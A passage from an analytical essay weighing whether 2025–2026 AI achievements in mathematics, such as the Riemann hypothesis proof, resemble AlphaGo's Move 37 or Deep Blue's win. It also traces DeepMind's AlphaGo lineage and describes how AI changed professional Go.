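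"Autonomously" is harder to assess. The percolation proof seems to have needed little expert help, since the employee who posted it was not a specialist, but it relied on Kozma and Nitzan's reduction. Alpöge supplied the strategy for the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's October papers are the strongest evidence for this condition, but OpenAI has not published its prompts for most of them.

The survey's description also included coming up with the theorems. In July Buzzard called machines "abysmal" at asking questions, saying that their questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. Nearly all of the year's well-known results answered questions that people had posed, but Quanta Magazine reports cases in which programs formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention. Before the November proof, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis.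 Claude could not, but while trying it found another new result about the zeta function and offered to write it up as a paper.

The Riemann proof contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and Alpöge probably did not write many of their statements himself. But they are steps towards a goal that Riemann set in 1859, and the survey presumably meant theorems that are interesting in their own right. On that reading, this is the only condition still in serious doubt. The milestone only had to be within a leading laboratory's reach, which makes the doubt smaller.

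## Move 37 and other comparisons between Go and mathematics

Mathematicians and journalists often explained the results of 2025 and 2026 by comparing them with "Move 37", AlphaGo's unexpected move in its second game against Lee Sedol, or with Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. Move 37 usually stands for originality, and Deep Blue for a machine that is better than the best human. People also use both names for any event that suddenly changed the standing of machines. These three claims need different evidence.

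### Originality

There is evidence that Move 37 was both unlikely and good. AlphaGo's policy network, trained on human games, apparently put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, and analysis with KataGo later found the move sound. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, until this move convinced him that it was creative. In mathematics, a proof checker can establish that an argument is correct, but no one has a figure for how unlikely a human was to think of it. The evidence for originality is therefore how surprised specialists are and how long they had failed to solve the problem.

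In March 2026 Hassabis wrote that AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system that improves computer programs, "had its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. He presumably meant its method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Anyone can check that the method works. The problem was clearly hard, since nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 in ordinary arithmetic for more than 50 years. It is less clear that the idea was strange. Three mathematicians published a version without complex numbers a month later, though by then they knew that 48 was possible.

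For Hassabis, an AI would show a higher form of creativity than Move 37 if it could invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. No rule decides whether a game is deep, so people would have to play it for years to find out. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is probably a new concept or theory that other mathematicians choose to build on.

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, published by August 2026, makes a similar distinction. It counts choosing a promising direction and noticing an unexpected connection as real creativity, the kind that produced grandmaster-level Go, but says that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. The Riemann proof does not clearly change this, because the plan behind it was Levent Alpöge's, and mathematicians do not yet understand the finished argument well enough to say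 how much new theory it contains.

Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford made a more specific comparison after GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196 in April 2026. He wrote that it was as if AI had discovered a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, explains that the convention was to begin by translating the problem from whole numbers into probability theory. The model kept the original formulation, but according to Terence Tao its solution implicitly linked numbers and probability.

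Lichtman's claim is easier to test than a general appeal to Move 37. If he is right, nearly all earlier attempts should start with the same translation, and several specialists have said that they did. The new route should also help with other problems, just as a new opening in Go proves useful when strong players adopt it. Daniel Litt was more reserved, calling the result "reasonably interesting", which he would not say of the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

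Marc Lackenby, an Oxford topologist, worked with DeepMind on connections between two areas of his subject, and the results made the cover of Nature in December 2021. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, he explains that the team's first conjecture was wrong because it left out a quantity that the AI had picked up but the mathematicians had dismissed as noise. Commentators had similarly taken Move 37 for a mistake. However, the program could not describe the connection, so Lackenby's team had to work it out and then prove it.

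### Deep Blue and the best human

In the same 2025 article, Kevin Buzzard used Deep Blue to explain why he was not yet impressed. He said chess programs had gradually improved for years, and something interesting happened only when one beat the best human. In mathematics, he said, no computer had yet offered a proof of a theorem "that no human can prove". He also said that no AI system had told mathematicians anything interesting that they did not already know.

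By May 2026 the answer to that question was yes, because an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Buzzard's main condition is harder to apply, since nobody can show that no human could ever prove a given theorem. In practice, the best evidence would be a machine solving a problem, without mathematicians' help, that good mathematicians had long failed to solve. They had long failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge supplied the strategy. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is a clearer case, because an internal model found the argument. The proof is short enough that a person might well have found it, but over several decades nobody had.

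Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the best chess player in the world, under rules that both sides had accepted. No result in mathematics can be exactly equivalent, because mathematicians have no champion and do not play matches. The closest substitute is a count of solved problems. In six months, AI contributed to resolving 32 of the 100 most-mentioned open problems. This is strong evidence that AI is superior at answering known questions, but not that it is better at the rest of a mathematician's work.

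Others have used Deep Blue to describe a change in opinion. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Scientific American took this to refer to the major change in thinking about machine intelligence that followed the chess match. Supporting such a claim would require records of what mathematicians thought before and after, and the existing records do not point to a single date. By February, Litt expected to lose his bet against AI. Roytburg reports that in July, the Jacobian counterexample was all Buzzard's department could talk about by lunchtime the day after it appeared. In November, the price of a bet on the P versus NP problem jumped after the Riemann proof.

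Kit Yates (2026), a mathematician at the University of Bath who had written the Live Science article, suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, published on 27 November, that the proof might be mathematics' Move 37 moment. He expects people to remember it as when they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. That is a claim about superiority and status, so Deep Blue would have been a closer comparison. The claim also goes further than the proof alone can justify, because the proof shows only that a mathematician working with Claude could do what no mathematician had managed alone.

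In a statement accompanying Hassabis's article in March, Lee Sedol described the match itself in similar terms, calling AlphaGo's lesson a preview of the AI era and a "roadmap from the future". His longer public remarks in August and September, before the Riemann proof, were about Go and work.

### Which systems descend from AlphaGo

Hassabis also says that AlphaGo's methods led to later successes in mathematics. He calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, says that AlphaGo inspired the approach behind Gemini's Olympiad gold, and compares AlphaEvolve's search through computer code with AlphaGo's search for the best move. Popular accounts can make bolder claims. In *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史*, a Taiwanese news article from 28 November, 吳 (2026) says that DeepMind extended the logic of self-play to science and so produced AlphaFold, its program for predicting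 protein shapes.

Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, draws the family tree more narrowly. She includes AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, MuZero, AlphaTensor and AlphaProof, along with programs for designing chips and for finding faster sorting routines. But despite their names, she does not think that AlphaFold, AlphaEvolve or AlphaCode, which writes programs for coding contests, inherit AlphaGo's ideas. A comparison of the parts mostly supports her:

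| System | What proposes the next step | Learned value estimate | Tree search | Learning from its own attempts | What judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Policy network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules of Go |
| AlphaTensor | Policy network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arithmetic |
| AlphaProof | Language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lean |
| Gemini Deep Think | Language model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Reinforcement learning, with few details | Human markers at the Olympiad |
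| AlphaEvolve | Language model | No | No | No | A program that scores each candidate |
| AlphaFold 2 | None; it predicts a whole structure | No | No | Only in a minor role | Measured protein structures |

AlphaTensor and AlphaProof share all of AlphaGo's main parts except an opponent. AlphaFold 2 shares little with AlphaGo beyond deep neural networks. It learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already measured, which is much closer to AlphaGo's supervised learning from human games than to its self-play. The Taiwanese article's account is therefore wrong.

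Hassabis's own account of AlphaFold is more careful. He writes that winning in Seoul convinced him the technology was ready for scientific problems, which is a claim about confidence and priorities. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) is consistent with this. Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at Google DeepMind, recalls that Hassabis persuaded him to join with a vision of AI as a tool for understanding nature, and that the company had by then demonstrated reinforcement learning on Atari games and Go. AlphaGo could have brought DeepMind people, money and ambition without contributing to AlphaFold's design.

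AlphaEvolve is the more interesting disagreement because it both searches and has an automatic judge. Its language model proposes changes to a program, a second program scores the results, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes. The summary of Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* attributes AlphaEvolve's success to searching whole algorithms instead of filling in templates that people had written, and stresses the need for trustworthy evaluators.

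Trying many candidates and keeping the ones that score well is much older than AlphaGo. AlphaGo added neural networks to guide the search, one suggesting moves and the other scoring positions. They were trained on human games and self-play. AlphaEvolve also uses a neural network to suggest what to try, but it has no learned value estimate and does not train its language model on the results. The stronger connection is the problem, since AlphaTensor had made multiplying small matrices a showcase at DeepMind and AlphaEvolve then improved on its result. Dean's classification is better if "descent" means method, while Hassabis's is defensible only as a loose analogy.

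The question can't be settled for the results that matter most to mathematicians, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how they trained the models that solved the famous problems of 2026. Outside mathematics, Dean credits AlphaGo's direct successors with useful but modest gains, such as about 4% in compressing YouTube videos with a version of MuZero, and 5% to 30% from systems specialised for particular problems.

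### What happened to professional Go

Go players have had superhuman programs for longer than mathematicians have. 吳 recounts that Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, gave himself a 60–70% chance against AI before playing AlphaGo in May 2017. AlphaGo won the best-of-three match in the first two games. Three months earlier, Leela had become the first strong program of this kind that players could use themselves, and professionals soon trained with it heavily.

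Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured how professional play changed after the release of the Go program Leela, using 750,990 moves from 25,033 games between 2015 and 2019. They compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after a Go program's preferred move. Before the release, the player's chance was on average 2.47 percentage points lower. Afterwards the average gap was about 0.76 points smaller, a fall of 30.5%. If the best move left a player with a 50% chance of winning, the average professional move left about 47.5% before the release and 48.3% after it.

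Players also made fewer serious errors, meaning moves that lost at least ten points, and their worst mistake in a game became 4 to 7 points smaller. The improvement was greatest early in the game and among young professionals.

Players learned from the same program that scored their moves, so a player who memorised the openings it rated highly would score better without necessarily understanding them. This could explain part of the early-game improvement. The sample also averages exactly 30 moves per game, while the games between Lee and AlphaGo lasted from 176 to 280. Choi and colleagues found that better moves led to more wins, but memorised openings can also help a player beat another professional. The study is good evidence that professionals learned to play more like the programs, but weaker evidence about why.

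Lee retired in 2019. In an August 2026 interview with a Korean newspaper, *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* (연, 2026), he said he was in a sense the first person to lose his job to AI. Tournaments still existed, but he had wanted to advance the game and show others a way forward, and he saw no point in continuing once players had to follow the machine. He had learned Go as an art without correct answers, but players now studied "while looking at the answer sheet". He said that if he could go back, he would still accept the match with AlphaGo but would prepare better.

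Lee sounded more hopeful at a public discussion on 9 September, which 장 (2026) reported in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*. He said that Shin Jin-seo, the current number one, was so far above him that he would need handicap stones, and gave AI as the reason. He also said that understanding even three of every ten moves a program suggests can be enough to make someone a top player, and that players' understanding had improved so much after years of study that they were starting to play a human style of Go again. These are one former champion's impressions, but they fit the study's finding that the effect depends on how well players can use the programs.

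### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin played a best-of-three match in Seoul against KataGo. According to 정's newspaper column *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (2026), he started with two handicap stones because the organisers accepted that KataGo was stronger. He lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second with a strategy he had prepared for more than a month. He won the third on 21 July by 11.5 points, after 221 moves (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

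The Korean press celebrated a comeback for humanity. Kellin Pelrine had repeatedly beaten a KataGo program with the ring strategy several years earlier, without receiving a handicap, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* was wrong to call Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. The ring strategy exploits a single blind spot, so Shin's match is probably better evidence of how the best human compares with KataGo in ordinary play.

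On that evidence, the machine is still ahead. Lee played AlphaGo without a handicap in 2016, while the world's best player in 2026 needed two extra stones to win two games out of three. That suggests a gap of roughly two amateur ranks, though three games are far too few for a reliable estimate.

In Go, the number of handicap stones shows how much help a person received. Mathematics has no comparable number for the help a person gives an AI by suggesting a strategy or picking out the correct steps from a failed attempt, and the companies often don't publish the prompts that would let outsiders judge it.

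### What carries over to mathematicians

The training effect seems likely to carry over to mathematics, at least in part. A Go program can rate any move a player wants to try, and professionals learned from this feedback. Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether the idea behind it is promising. Language models can comment on ideas, though less reliably. If mathematics follows Go, younger people may gain the most.

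A common hope is that machine proofs will be readable because machine play is. In *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, which appeared by June 2026, Dahlgren notes that most moves by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, look standard to experts, with only a few surprises. She reasons that most AI proofs should likewise remain understandable. The evidence since then is mixed. Roman Sauer recognised his own recent technique in two of OpenAI's October solutions, but the Riemann proof arrived as 17 million lines of Lean. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard on it: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Copying a good move is also much easier than understanding it, as shown by Lee's estimate that a top player may understand three moves in ten.

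Professional Go survived because its audience wants to watch people play each other, and every game is new. A theorem can be proved for the first time only once, so if a machine proves it, the mathematician who was working on it loses the chance of priority, even if the human proof would have been better. Mathematicians who want to make discoveries are in much the same position as Lee, who felt his role had lost its meaning even though tournaments continued. Yates expects producing proofs to become less of a bottleneck, and Tao has argued that the profession should give less credit for being first and more for explaining and organising results.

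Go also does not test the ability to choose a question, because its rules fix the goal. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis writes that one of his best theorems is shockingly easy to prove once the preliminary ideas are in place, and that those ideas are easier still. The hard part was finding the right concepts and the right statement. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi in May that choosing problems is a judgement call that humans would keep making for a while. This could change, since programs already propose conjectures, but beating a champion at Go is not evidence either way.

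The disagreement over understanding is partly about what a proof is for. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argued in December that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it, so the AI results do not qualify. They point out that mathematicians' own proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, which suggests that certainty was never the only aim. But certainty is also useful. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the Lean proof makes all of them unconditional, whether or not anyone can explain the proof.

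A win in Go needs no improvement, even if nobody understands the winning move, but mathematicians routinely look for better arguments for theorems they already know to be true. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer of 2026, Tao described this as giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Michael Rubinstein's unfinished guide to the Riemann proof is an early attempt to do this.
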